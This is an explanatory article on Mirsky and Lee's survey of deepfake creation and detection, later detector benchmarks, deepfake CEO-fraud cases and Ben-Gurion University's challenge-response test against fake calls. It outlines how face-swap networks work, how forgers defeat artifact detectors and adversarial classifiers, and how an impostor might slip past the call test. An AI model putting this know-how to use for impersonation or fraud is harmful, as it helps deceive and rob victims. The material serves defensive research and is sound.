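# The Mirsky–Lee survey of deepfakes and Ben-Gurion University's work on fake calls

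## The survey and its account of how deepfakes are made

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording that a neural network has generated and that people take for genuine. The word combines "fake" with "deep learning", which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It became widely known at the end of 2017, after a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in by software. In 2018 BuzzFeed used the same user's software to make a video of Barack Obama giving a talk on the subject, and academic interest grew quickly. Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, counted 3 articles on deepfakes in 2017 and more than 250 from 2018 to 2020.

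Yisroel Mirsky and Wenke Lee, both computer security researchers, wrote their survey because they knew of no other work that covered deepfake techniques and their difficulties in technical detail. In 41 pages, they explain how the networks that fake faces and bodies work, review other researchers' proposed detection methods, and warn against relying on those methods alone. They discuss voices only briefly. They posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv in April 2020 and revised it that September. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* then published it as article 7 of volume 54, issue 1. The journal's pages are dated December 2020, but Ben-Gurion University gives the publication date as 31 July 2021, so citations to either year refer to the same article.

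The survey is the work of researchers at two universities, Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Beer-Sheva, Israel, and the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. Mirsky received his doctorate from Ben-Gurion in 2018 and then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow in Lee's research labs at Georgia Tech, according to the speaker's biography in Ben-Gurion University's *S³ Seminar* (2025). The article lists both universities as Mirsky's addresses and only Georgia Tech as Lee's. Mirsky later returned to Ben-Gurion, where he heads the Offensive AI Research Lab, a group within the university's Cyber Security Research Center that studies how attackers use AI. The lab's *What is Offensive AI?* dates the group to 2020, the year of the survey. The research center is part of Cyber@BGU, which Ben-Gurion University's *Securing the Connected World* (2019) describes as the umbrella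 organization for the university's work on cyber security, big data and applied AI. Cyber@BGU lists both Mirsky and Lee on its website, and the lab includes the survey among its publications.

### Definition and categories

Mirsky and Lee define a deepfake as "believable media generated by a deep neural network". They mean believable to a human, which separates deepfakes from adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has crafted so that a machine-learning model misreads them. The distinction is not always sharp, because some fakes deceive both people and machines. *CT-GAN* (2019), an earlier paper by Mirsky, Tom Mahler, Ilan Shelef and Yuval Elovici, describes a system that adds signs of lung cancer to three-dimensional CT scans or removes them. The team hired three radiologists to read 70 tampered scans mixed with 30 authentic ones. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients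 whose scans had gained a fake tumor, and declared healthy 94% of those whose real tumor had been removed from the scan. A leading automatic screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered.

The survey divides fake images of people into four categories. Reenactment makes the impersonated person (the one whose face or voice appears in the fake) follow the movements or speech of someone else, the driver. Replacement puts one person's face in place of another's. Editing alters attributes such as age, hair, weight or clothing, and synthesis produces a face or body that belongs to nobody. Mirsky and Lee's own terms are "source" and "target", but the impersonated person is the target in reenactment and the source in a face swap.

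Reenactment comes in five kinds, according to what the driver controls:

- Expression reenactment is the most common, and usually carries the mouth and the position of the head along with the expression. Film and game studios use it to adjust an actor's performance after shooting.
- Mouth reenactment, or dubbing, makes the lips follow another person's mouth or simply a recording of speech, for example to fit a translated soundtrack.
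- Gaze reenactment changes the direction of the eyes and the position of the eyelids. It can keep up the appearance of eye contact in a video interview.
- Pose reenactment turns the head. Its main use has been to rotate faces in security footage to the front so that recognition software can handle them.
- Body reenactment transfers the pose of the whole body, as when an amateur appears to dance like a professional.

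The survey distinguishes two kinds of replacement, swaps and transfers. In a swap, the new face moves with the expressions of the person whose face it covers, so that person is the driver. A transfer only carries the content across, as when a fashion company shows a customer in different outfits.

The survey concentrates on reenactment and replacement because they give an attacker control over somebody's identity. With reenactment, the attacker decides what the impersonated person appears to say and do, either in a recording or in a live conversation with a colleague or relative who trusts that person. An attacker can use replacement to humiliate or blackmail someone, or can put the person's face on a look-alike's body to get much of the effect of a full reenactment. Mirsky and Lee also justify the choice by saying that editing and synthesis have no clear attack goal. This reason is less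 convincing because a page later they mention software that removes the clothes from a victim's picture and predators who change their apparent age. Control over identity is the better reason, and it also applies to fake calls.

### Encoders, decoders and adversarial training

Most of the methods in the survey are built from two devices, often combined. One is the encoder-decoder network. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called an encoding, and the decoder turns an encoding back into a picture. Because the network is narrower in the middle than at either end, the encoding can't hold every pixel, and training pushes the network to summarize what the picture contains. A pair trained simply to reproduce its input is called an autoencoder. The pair is useful for forgery because a developer can change the encoding, or send it to a different decoder, and get a different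 picture.

The other device is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It has a generator G, which produces a picture G(z) from random numbers z, and a discriminator D, which takes a picture and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))),

where x is a real picture. This sum is high when the discriminator scores real pictures near 1 and generated ones near 0. The same training adjusts the generator to decrease the second term, log(1 − D(G(z))), which falls as generated pictures get higher scores. Each network thus changes the conditions under which the other trains. Ideally the process ends when the discriminator can no longer separate generated pictures from real ones. The developer then throws the discriminator away and keeps the generator.

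A deepfake system usually has to produce a picture of a particular person doing a particular thing, so random numbers are not enough as an input. Pix2pix therefore gives its generator, an encoder-decoder, an image as a guide, such as a drawing of where the eyes and lips should be. But it trains on matched pairs, which for two different people would mean photographs with the same expression, and collecting these is slow and sometimes impractical. CycleGAN avoids the pairs by using two GANs, one to convert the first kind of picture into the second and one to convert it back, and by penalizing differences between the original picture and the result of converting it and then converting it back. Other developers take all their training frames from one video of the impersonated person.

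The network is part of a four-step pipeline, though many systems skip some steps. Software first finds the face in a frame and crops it. It then extracts an intermediate representation, such as landmarks (points tracked along the eyes, mouth and jaw) or the parameters of a three-dimensional model of the head. Next, the network generates a new face from this representation and a driving signal, which may be another face or audio. Finally, the software blends the generated face back into the original frame.

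Mirsky and Lee list several ways this can go wrong. If a hand, hair or glasses cover part of the face, the output may contain cropped or inconsistent features. Most networks process each frame separately, so the video flickers or jitters. They also describe what they call identity leakage, in which some of the driver's appearance comes through in the fake. In 2020, researchers had partial remedies for all of these problems, such as extra networks that fill in hidden areas or a second discriminator that examines sequences of frames.

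### The original face swap

The method that the Reddit user published is simple enough to follow completely. Let A be the impersonated person and B the driver, whose video the forger wants to alter. The system has a single encoder, En, and two decoders, De_A and De_B. The forger trains them together as two autoencoders on cropped pictures of the two faces:

De_A(En(picture of A)) ≈ the same picture of A

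De_B(En(picture of B)) ≈ the same picture of B

Decoder A draws only person A and decoder B draws only person B, so each can store its person's permanent features, such as the shape of the nose or the color of the skin, in its weights. The encoding has to supply whatever changes from one picture to the next, such as whether the mouth is open, which way the head points, and where the light falls. Because the same encoder processes both people's pictures, their encodings lie in a shared space, and a smile by B has a similar encoding to a smile by A.

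After training, the forger takes a frame of B and crosses the connections:

De_A(En(picture of B)) = the deepfake

Suppose B is smiling with the head turned to the left. The encoder summarizes the smile and the turn, and decoder A, which can only draw A, draws A with the same smile and turn. The software pastes this face over B's and repeats this for each frame. The finished video keeps B's body, hair and room.

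The two training equations do not guarantee a clean division between identity and expression, which is one reason later tools extended them. FaceSwap-GAN added a discriminator and CycleGAN's round-trip penalty, which can reduce identity leakage. DeepFaceLab, one of the most popular open-source successors, randomly distorts its training faces so that the network works better when A and B have differently shaped heads. Both tools remained one-to-one, so each new pair of people requires new training. According to Mirsky and Lee's comparison of replacement methods, this training takes 2,000 to 5,000 portraits.

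### What a better fake cost in 2020

Much of the research the survey reviews aimed to avoid that requirement. Mirsky and Lee sort models into one-to-one, many-to-one (any driver, but a fixed impersonated person) and many-to-many, the last of which work for any two people without new training. By 2019 nearly all new work on expression reenactment was many-to-many. The difference is considerable for an attacker, who can easily film a driver but may find that no footage of the victim exists.

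In 2017 researchers built a reenactment model of Barack Obama from 17 hours of video. A network converted speech into a sequence of mouth shapes. The system then built the mouth region from stored frames with similar shapes, copied fine detail in the teeth from other frames, and adjusted the timing of the video so that the head movements fit the words. Three years later Mirsky and Lee still thought the result more believable than recent work. But that much footage exists only for people who are often on camera, such as actors, politicians and chief executives.

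The First Order Motion Model of 2019 is at the other end, since it can animate a single photograph. It finds key points in the driver's video and describes how the area around each one moves, including rotation and stretching. It applies the same movement to the photograph, then predicts which parts the movement has uncovered and fills them in. Filling in is the weak point of any one-picture method, because the model has to make up what the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth behind a closed mouth or the side of a head photographed from the front. Several methods lay between the extremes, including one that needed about a minute of video. Mirsky and Lee judged that a handful of reference pictures gave the best balance of data and quality. They also cite work that had already cloned a voice from five seconds of audio.

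Faster generation also meant lower quality. High-resolution models are slow because they have many parameters, and some models run several networks in sequence or process several frames together to keep the motion steady. Of the papers they reviewed, Mirsky and Lee knew of only five that claimed real-time output, and they thought the results tended to be blurry or to distort the face. One of the five, FSGAN, ran at 30 frames per second. Mirsky and Lee expected an attacker to run a good model at low resolution for speed, and to accept poor texture sooner than a misshapen face. They also thought that a victim who was under pressure and had a plausible story to respond to would probably accept an imperfect fake. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it explains why they took live impersonation seriously while the images were still poor.

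Availability also matters. A criminal gains little by rebuilding a system from a scientific paper if a working one is free to download, so a mediocre method with public code may do more harm than an excellent one without it. States are the exception because they have time and money to spend. On these grounds, Mirsky and Lee picked the First Order Motion Model as the most significant tool for facial reenactment and DeepFaceLab for face replacement. Programmers had already turned the First Order Motion Model into Avatarify, a free program for video chats. Mirsky and Lee called their selection subjective because nobody had trained the competing methods on the same data and asked people to compare the results.

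Nearly all the systems available at the time shared some limits. Reenactments always faced the camera, which made the performance static. Hair, teeth, tongues and shadows rarely looked right, and systems had trouble with hands, especially when they touched the face. The quality of a fake also depended on the driver's acting, because the software copied the driver's movements without reproducing the impersonated person's mannerisms.

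### The generators that came later

The survey's technical chapters now describe an earlier generation of tools, and its list of basic network types does not include diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains. *Why Fake?* (2026) traces face swapping from encoder-decoders that needed training for each person, through many-to-many models such as SimSwap, to diffusion models. According to *CAST* (2025), diffusion models produce more realistic results than GANs, allow finer control over the content, and are increasingly used for both swapping and reenactment.

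The change is not complete. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes ten generation methods from 2021 to 2024. Five use diffusion, three still use GANs, one warps a still image, and one, SyncTalk, uses a neural radiance field, a network that represents a scene in three dimensions and can render it from different angles. The paper singles out SyncTalk and three diffusion systems as state of the art. GANs are still used where speed matters, for example in FaceFusion, a program that combines face swapping and lip-syncing in real time.

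The survey's categories have held up better than the networks it describes. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) still divides manipulated faces into swaps and reenactments, and lists DeepFaceLab among early practical systems. The trade-off between speed and quality has changed the most. VASA-1 is one of the diffusion systems that Hasan and colleagues rank highest for realism and steady motion. It generates matching facial expressions and head movements from speech in real time, for people who were not in its training data.

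## The survey's case against relying on detectors

Deepfake generators leave faults, or artifacts, in their output, and most of the countermeasures that Mirsky and Lee reviewed look for them. This is passive detection, which analyzes a picture or recording without interacting with the person who sent it. Some methods search for one kind of artifact, while others let a neural network find its own cues.

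### How the survey sorts detectors

Mirsky and Lee list seven kinds of artifact. Blending, environment and forensic artifacts can appear in a single frame, while the other four need a stretch of video:

- Blending artifacts lie along the edge where software has pasted a generated face into the frame. One team trained a network to trace this edge on simple splices of similar faces, with no deepfakes among them, so that it would learn the seam and ignore the quirks of any one generator.
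- Environment artifacts are mismatches between the face and the rest of the picture, for instance in lighting or sharpness. One detector encodes the face separately from the hair and background, and gives a classifier the difference between the two encodings.
- Forensic artifacts are faint patterns that people don't notice. GANs leave characteristic fingerprints in their pictures, which can survive compression. Pasted content can also disturb the noise that a camera's sensor adds to a picture.
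- Behavior artifacts are mannerisms that don't fit the impersonated person. Researchers have modeled the habits of world leaders from recorded footage for this purpose. Another method needs no footage and compares the emotion in the voice with the emotion in the face.
- Physiology artifacts are missing or irregular signs of a living body, such as blinking or the pulse, which a camera can pick up from changes in the blood under the skin.
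- Synchronization artifacts are disagreements between speech and mouth. The lips have to close for B, P and M, and deepfakes often fail to close them.
- Coherence artifacts are flickers and jitters between frames. One detector predicts the next frame and treats a large error as a sign of forgery.

Mirsky and Lee call detection methods "undirected" if they don't specify a cue in advance. In classification, developers train a network on examples labeled real or fake so that it learns the difference. One team combined the predictions of seven such networks and got fewer false positives than any of them produced alone. In anomaly detection, developers train the network only on genuine material. One system learns to reconstruct real faces, then compares its encoding of a new picture with its encoding of the reconstruction. A large difference suggests a fake. Because anomaly detection makes no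 assumptions about what fakes look like, Mirsky and Lee thought it generalized better to unknown generators.

Many of the detectors in the survey's summary table have accuracies above 95%, but the table gives only each team's best reported result.

### The arms-race argument

Mirsky and Lee did not expect such scores to last. They observed that most detectors are built as if forgers will not adapt. Researchers collect fakes, find a difference between them and genuine media, and test the detector on similar fakes. But a forger who learns which difference the detector relies on can change the generator to remove it.

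A forger can defeat an artifact detector by repairing only the flaw it measures. A developer can do this during training by penalizing the generator for the flaw, just as a GAN penalizes it for unrealistic pictures. A generator can learn to imitate a pulse this way. Some cues disappear even when nobody is trying to deceive a detector. For example, a system that generates the whole frame leaves no seam around the face.

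Mirsky and Lee's point that a forger needs only one repair holds for a detector that checks one cue. If a detector checks several, the forger has to repair them all without introducing new faults, and the survey contains no estimate of how difficult that would be. It is probably hardest in a live conversation, where each extra processing step delays the output.

A classifier that learns its own cues doesn't rely on a single flaw that forgers could fix, but they can fool it with adversarial examples, which are fakes altered too slightly for people to notice. Alterations designed to fool one model often fool others, even those trained on different data. By 2020 researchers had fooled deepfake classifiers without knowing anything about them or their training sets, so keeping a detector secret offers only limited protection.

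Mirsky and Lee supported the argument with AUC scores from a recent benchmark. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Detectors scored 0.86 on Google's DFD dataset, 0.76 on Facebook's DFDC, and 0.66 on Celeb-DF. Mirsky and Lee took this as evidence that the best detectors' performance was falling rapidly as deepfakes improved.

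All three datasets came out within a month of each other at the end of 2019, so the figures can't show much about change over time. They do show that detectors of one period did fairly well on one collection of fakes and poorly on another. That is already a serious problem for anyone who has to choose a detector before knowing which fakes will arrive. To measure a decline in performance, researchers would have to run the same detectors on fakes from successive years.

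### The cost of false alarms

A detector that is nearly always right can still cause trouble if it examines enough material. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that a detector wrongly flags as fake. Mirsky and Lee objected even to a rate of 0.001, given the millions of images that people publish online every day. (They called this rate "far too low", but evidently meant that it was too high.) Suppose that a platform receives ten million genuine images a day:

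10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 false alarms a day

Suppose also that 10,000 fakes arrive on the same day and the detector catches 90% of them. It raises 9,000 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so more than half of the pictures it flags are genuine. Real detectors may do much worse. One in the survey's table has a false alarm rate of 0.03, which would mean 300,000 false alarms a day.

By contrast, at a false-alarm rate of 0.001, a fact-checker who examines a thousand doubtful pictures a year can expect at most one false alarm, and can check it by other means. The objection is therefore strong against automatically screening everything people upload, but fairly weak against using a detector on items somebody already has reason to doubt.

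### What Mirsky and Lee recommended

Mirsky and Lee wanted more work on out-of-band defences, which check something other than the content itself. Their main example is provenance, a trustworthy record of where a picture or video came from. The proposals they cite include keeping such records on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter) and having both people and AI rank content for reliability. Better generators don't weaken provenance, because it doesn't depend on faults in the fake. But it needs wide adoption, because a missing record is poor evidence of forgery as long as most genuine videos have none.

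Mirsky and Lee also recommended protecting images in advance. Before publishing a photograph, its owner adds a small amount of crafted noise, using adversarial examples against the forger. The noise can prevent deepfake software from finding the face properly, or change the apparent identity so that an automated search for pictures of that person misses the photograph. As with detectors, a forger can respond by changing software, and the method does not protect photographs that are already online.

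A third suggestion was to study the theoretical limits of the attacks. If researchers could find the shortest delay with which a model can produce a fake, a defender might use that limit to recognize one in a live conversation. Mirsky and Lee gave voice cloning from a few seconds of speech as an example of an attack this could help detect.

Mirsky and Lee did not advise abandoning detectors. They called them a "modest defense for the time being" and thought that they made forgery harder. They also allowed that making a fake good enough to pass might eventually take more time and resources than a common attacker has. They objected to relying on content analysis alone, which they thought would leave defenders always reacting to the last attack.

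### Detectors and newer fakes

The most thorough test of this on real-world material is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which came five years after the survey. Its researchers collected items that people had flagged as possibly manipulated during 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit detection service that journalists and fact-checkers used. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labeled the items by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI generation, and left out any they couldn't classify.

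The team first ran nine published detectors, three for each medium, without retraining them. On the datasets their developers had used, the detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00. On the new collection, the best reached 0.63 and several were close to 0.5. The paper gives the average fall in AUC as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure looks too high, since the scores in the paper's table give a fall of about 41%. Even with the smaller fall, the video detectors were only slightly better than guessing.

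Chandra and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024. The table shows the best accuracy in each group.

| Medium | Best retrained open-source detector | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 69% | 82% |

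Retraining the detectors helped a great deal with video and audio. They had been 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, and after retraining that gap was 5%. This suggests that much of the original failure came from old training data.

No commercial model reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues give as a lower bound for trained human analysts. They infer that bound from a double-checked sample in which labelers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items. This is weaker evidence than a test of accuracy, because two labelers can make the same mistake. The audio results probably overstate the commercial products' accuracy, because when the labelers could not trace a recording, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

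The collection is harder for detectors than ordinary internet traffic because people submitted items they could not judge themselves. It is a fair test for a newsroom but too severe for a platform that mostly handles uncontroversial material.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that uses fully generated videos. It contains 271 real clips of one person speaking in public and 2,420 imitations from seven video generators, released between July 2025 and March 2026. The team tested nine recent detectors trained on a face-manipulation dataset from 2019. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

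This comparison comes closer than the 2019 scores to showing what happens when generators improve, because the same nine detectors were tested on both collections. But the type of fake also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. DF26 clips are silent, five-second videos of entirely invented scenes. The three open-source generators took 3 to 33 minutes to make each clip on a powerful graphics processor, so the results offer little evidence about fakes in a live call.

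Two other papers from 2026 describe a similar gap. According to *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, earlier research attributed much of detectors' apparent progress to shortcuts, in which they learned incidental features of a dataset instead of evidence of forgery. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. That finding is the most relevant to an opponent who adapts, because neither Deepfake-Eval-2024 nor DF26 tests detectors against someone who has studied them and is trying to evade them. Those two tests mainly confirm that detectors generalize badly to unfamiliar fakes.

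The best evidence in favor of detectors comes from the same two benchmarks. Shykula and colleagues retrained the highest-scoring detector on just 71 official-statement clips from one open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which were used in the training. On Google's Veo 3.1, it rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Mirsky and Lee warned about this kind of reactive race, but each round may require as few as 71 clips. It is hard to know which clips to use, however. Training on a second generator barely changed the average score, training on a third lowered it, and even the successful version did no better than before on clips from the fourth commercial generator, Kling 3.0.

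Detectors should also be compared with the alternative, which is often a person's own eyes. In 232 sessions, volunteers, most of them students at technical universities, recognized 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. With one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a still image, they recognized only 25.2% of the fakes. They called real videos fake almost as often (24.0%), so they in effect could not tell these clips from genuine footage. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on the same clips without any retraining, so they were evidently detecting traces that people could not see.

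The best commercial image detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024 found 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. A journalist could take a flag from it very seriously, though the lack of a flag would mean much less. Since about 63% of the images in the collection were fake, these figures imply a false alarm rate of roughly 1%. That is about ten times the rate in Mirsky and Lee's example, so the same detector would be a poor choice for screening every image on a large platform.

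### Fraud and live impersonation

Mirsky and Lee also expected attackers to use deepfakes increasingly for profit, with more scams against companies and individuals. They expected that as real-time deepfakes became more realistic, hacking groups would use them for reconnaissance, and states would use them for espionage and sabotage by impersonating officials or family members.

The survey cites a 2019 case in which a fraudster used a cloned voice to cheat a chief executive out of $243,000, which it rounds to $250,000. Losses in later cases were far larger. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were deepfakes.

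The largest of these cases is still before the courts. On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the department's term for what news reports call AI. Police had arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests were pending when the department announced the indictment. Prosecutors allege that the men and their associates stole about $129 million. Six victims listed in Greig's *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (2026), including two hospitals and a bank, account for about $32 million of this.

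According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the alleged scheme began with an email to an employee that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The defendants then allegedly used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call. The supposed executive referred the employee to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and gave the payment instructions. One defendant allegedly used a handwritten script to play the lawyer. This part of the scheme may not have needed a deepfake, because an employee who had never met the lawyer could not have recognized a wrong voice.

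Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, describes an impersonation attempt that failed in October 2024. An employee of a New York investment firm authorized a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it. Giving a second department control over payments protects a firm however convincing the impostor is.

These cases bear out the forecast about profit. The evidence for live impersonation is less clear. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters in the Arup case had prepared their video in advance from downloaded footage, which would mean they played a recording into the call. Published accounts of the indictment in the 2026 case describe AI voices and faces in calls but don't specify whether software generated them during the conversation. A voice that answers an employee's questions suggests live generation, but a fraudster could also play prepared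 clips and keep the call short.

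## Testing a caller with a task that deepfakes do badly

A fraudster who fakes a voice during a call can't prepare everything in advance, because the other person may ask for something unexpected. Mirsky's lab built a challenge-response test that exploits this weakness. The person who receives the call, or a program acting for them, asks the caller to perform a task that should be easy for a person but hard for deepfake software, such as singing a few notes, and checks the result. The lab calls this an active defence, in contrast to passive detection.

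### From rtCaptcha to DF-Captcha

Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters, to tell people from automated programs. Two years before the survey, Wenke Lee helped adapt them to faces and voices in *rtCaptcha* (Uzun, Chung and colleagues, 2018), a login test for phones in which users film themselves saying the answer to a CAPTCHA. People responded in less than a second, while automated solvers needed 6.22 seconds on average, so an attacker's software had too little time to solve the puzzle and generate a matching video. But the team considered only automated attacks. They excluded impostors who solve the puzzle themselves and answer through live reenactment, because they thought this impractical on a large scale.

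Mirsky designed a test for this human impostor in *DF-Captcha*, a draft he posted in August 2022 and based on a provisional patent application from 1 January that year. An impostor can understand any instruction, so the test has to ask for a sound or picture that is hard for a deepfake to produce. The draft's video tasks include folding an ear, dropping an object and stroking one's hair. The voice tasks include whistling, humming and imitating an accent. A small model, trained only on genuine recordings of people doing the same task, would look for anomalies in the reply. Mirsky's patent filing *Prevention of Fake Calls* describes the method more generally as setting a task that triggers anomalies in a deepfake algorithm and then searching for them.

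Mirsky's only evidence at this stage was a demonstration. He used the First Order Motion Model to animate a single photograph live at 35 frames per second, performed some of the tasks, and printed frames in which the fake broke down. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, turned the draft into a working system for voice calls and tested it. They chose voice because an attacker can place a phone call more easily than a video call. For video, they offered only another demonstration at 35 frames per second, using Avatarify, and did not measure how often a person or program would detect the fake.

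### Why calls are hard to protect

Frankovits and Mirsky (2023), in *Discussion Paper*, explained why they did not expect ordinary detectors to solve the problem. A detector on a phone or laptop has limited computing power and has to keep up with the conversation. Running it only at the start of the call saves power, but an attacker can then speak in their own voice until the check is over. Calls also compress sound and video, which weakens the traces that detectors look for, and an attacker can increase the compression without arousing suspicion. Some victims will also ignore a correct warning. An employee whose boss seems to be on the line, angry and insisting on a payment, may prefer to believe that the detector is wrong.

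Frankovits and Mirsky thought perfect deepfakes were inevitable, and expected methods that rely only on artifacts to become ineffective "in a matter of years". They based this on ten years of improvement in generated faces. Three years later, the prediction has not come true for every detector. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested their own passive detector on recordings that included fakes from 138 speech systems, and it was right 94.5% of the time. But they had trained it on public and internal data, and the test recordings came from research collections, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar systems or compressed phone calls.

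Frankovits and Mirsky recommended active and out-of-band defences because they thought a lasting defence has to work even if the media contains no trace of AI. The lab's call test only partly meets this condition, because one of its checks still has to detect the artifacts that the test provokes. A generator would pass if it could perform every task convincingly, in the impersonated person's voice and without delay.

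### How the call test works

The 2023 system handles a call in six steps:

1. The user, or a rule the user has chosen, diverts a suspicious call to the system. A rule might divert every caller who is not in the user's address book.
2. The system asks for the caller's name and keeps the recording as a voice sample.
3. It picks a task at random and then a particular version of it, such as which tune to hum. A synthetic voice gives the instructions, and a tone tells the caller to begin.
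4. It records the reply for a fixed number of seconds.
5. It gives the reply four scores, for time, realism, task and identity.
6. If the reply passes, the user hears the recording of the name and decides whether to take the call. If it fails, the system drops the call and gives the user the recordings and the reason.

A higher score is worse in all four cases. The time score is the delay between the tone and the caller's first sound. The realism score comes from a deepfake detector and measures how unnatural the reply sounds. The task score is the estimated probability that the reply does not contain the task. For identity, a voice-recognition network turns the name recording and the reply into two lists of numbers, and the score is the squared distance between them. The reply passes only if

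delay < φ₁, realism score < φ₂, identity score < φ₃ and task score < φ₄,

where each φ is a threshold that the operator sets. Lower thresholds catch more fakes but also reject more genuine callers.

Suppose the system asks a fraudster to sing. If the fraudster sings through the voice software, the output should sound distorted and fail the realism check. Staying silent or simply talking fails the task check. If the fraudster switches the software off and sings unaided, the singing voice won't match the voice that gave the name. Recording the song and putting it through a slower, better program takes too long, because the reply has to begin within about a second of the tone.

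Yasur and colleagues rated humming as hard to fake in every respect, but in their experiment the identity model performed poorly on hums and coughs, which carry little of a person's voice. A fraudster may therefore be able to switch the software off and hum. Clapping is an even weaker test because it contains no voice, and the team's table of tasks lists turning off the software and clapping as a way round it. Asking the caller to talk and clap at once gives the identity model a voice to check, but a well-prepared attacker can record the clap with a second microphone and mix it into the converted speech. Clapping mainly catches attackers who send every sound through the software.

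Playing the name recording to the user also prevents a fraudster from taking the whole test in their own voice and switching on the deepfake afterwards. The system has no sample of the impersonated person's voice, so it can only check whether the same voice gave the name and did the task. The user has to judge whether it is the right voice.

Live voice software can be fast enough to pass the time check. The lab counts a voice system as real-time if its delay from microphone to loudspeaker is at most one second, and *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) cites streaming systems with delays below a tenth of a second, which would begin their reply well within the limit.

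### Why unusual tasks should be hard

These systems use voice conversion, which turns the driver's speech into the same words in the impersonated person's voice. The software cuts the sound into frames of between 10 milliseconds and a second and converts them one after another. Its developers train it on speech and reward it for sounding realistic and for sounding like the right person.

An attacker who wants the system to do more faces several difficulties, starting with finding recordings. One of the better systems needs 20 to 30 minutes of the impersonated person's voice. If that person is well known, the attacker can take this from interviews, but interviews rarely include singing, yawning or throat-clearing. A system that copies a voice from a few seconds of speech avoids this problem, though the quality is usually lower. Its developers would still have to collect recordings of many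 other people attempting each task and train the system to reproduce those sounds in a new voice.

The software would also need more detailed input to handle singing and clapping, which cover a wider range of frequencies than speech, and probably a larger and slower network. Yasur and colleagues compare their best voice system, which has about 53 million parameters, with image generators that can produce nearly anything, which have 3.5 to 4.6 billion. Each new training goal competes with the existing ones, so a system that learns to sing may become worse at talking.

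In *Business execs are facing a new threat*, Kahn (2022) reports Mirsky's simple version of the argument, which is that a model needs thousands of examples of people doing an unusual thing before it can imitate it. An attacker who trained a video model on people passing a pencil in front of their face would probably still fail if the defender asked them to use a mug instead.

From this, Mirsky concluded that defenders can add tasks more easily than attackers can improve their generators, which would reverse the arms race described in the survey. The claim is plausible, but neither he nor his colleagues measured the effort required on either side. Adding a task takes work. In the 2023 experiments, the team trained a separate recognition model for each task on volunteers' recordings, and someone also has to confirm that ordinary callers can do the task and that current deepfakes can't. A single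 generator trained on a wide range of sounds might defeat many tasks at once. Yasur and colleagues accepted that future systems may not share the present limits, although they expected the problems of data and training to last for the near future.

### The listening study

To find out how serious the threat already was, Yasur and colleagues played fake voices to 41 volunteers. They looked at 25 recent papers on voice cloning and chose four systems with public code that could convert speech in real time. They added a fifth, ASSEM-VC, which processes a whole recording at once, so it could not run in a live call. Each volunteer rated 90 clips, 30 genuine and 12 from each system, on a scale from 1 (fake) to 5 (real). The clips lasted four to seven seconds, and the team filtered them to sound like a phone line.

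People use rating scales differently, so the team set a separate limit for each volunteer. The limit was the volunteer's average rating for genuine clips minus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely those ratings were spread. The team counted the volunteer as fooled by any fake rated above this limit. For example, if a volunteer's ratings for genuine clips averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 1, any fake they rated above 3 counted as fooling them.

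StarGANv2-VC, the most convincing of the five systems, fooled listeners 46% of the time. This does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that most of the volunteers could not tell real audio from fake. Listeners who could not tell the difference would have accepted fakes as often as genuine clips. The limit is generous enough that at least half of the genuine clips a volunteer rates score above it, and about 84% do if the ratings follow a bell curve.

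A second experiment comes closer to the abstract's claim. The volunteers heard two genuine samples of a person's voice, then rated how closely four more clips, two of them fake, matched it. Most of the fakes from the two best systems scored no more than one standard deviation below the average for genuine clips. This shows that the systems copied a person's voice fairly well, but not that the fakes sounded human. The team pointed out that their volunteers, unlike most victims, were listening for fakes.

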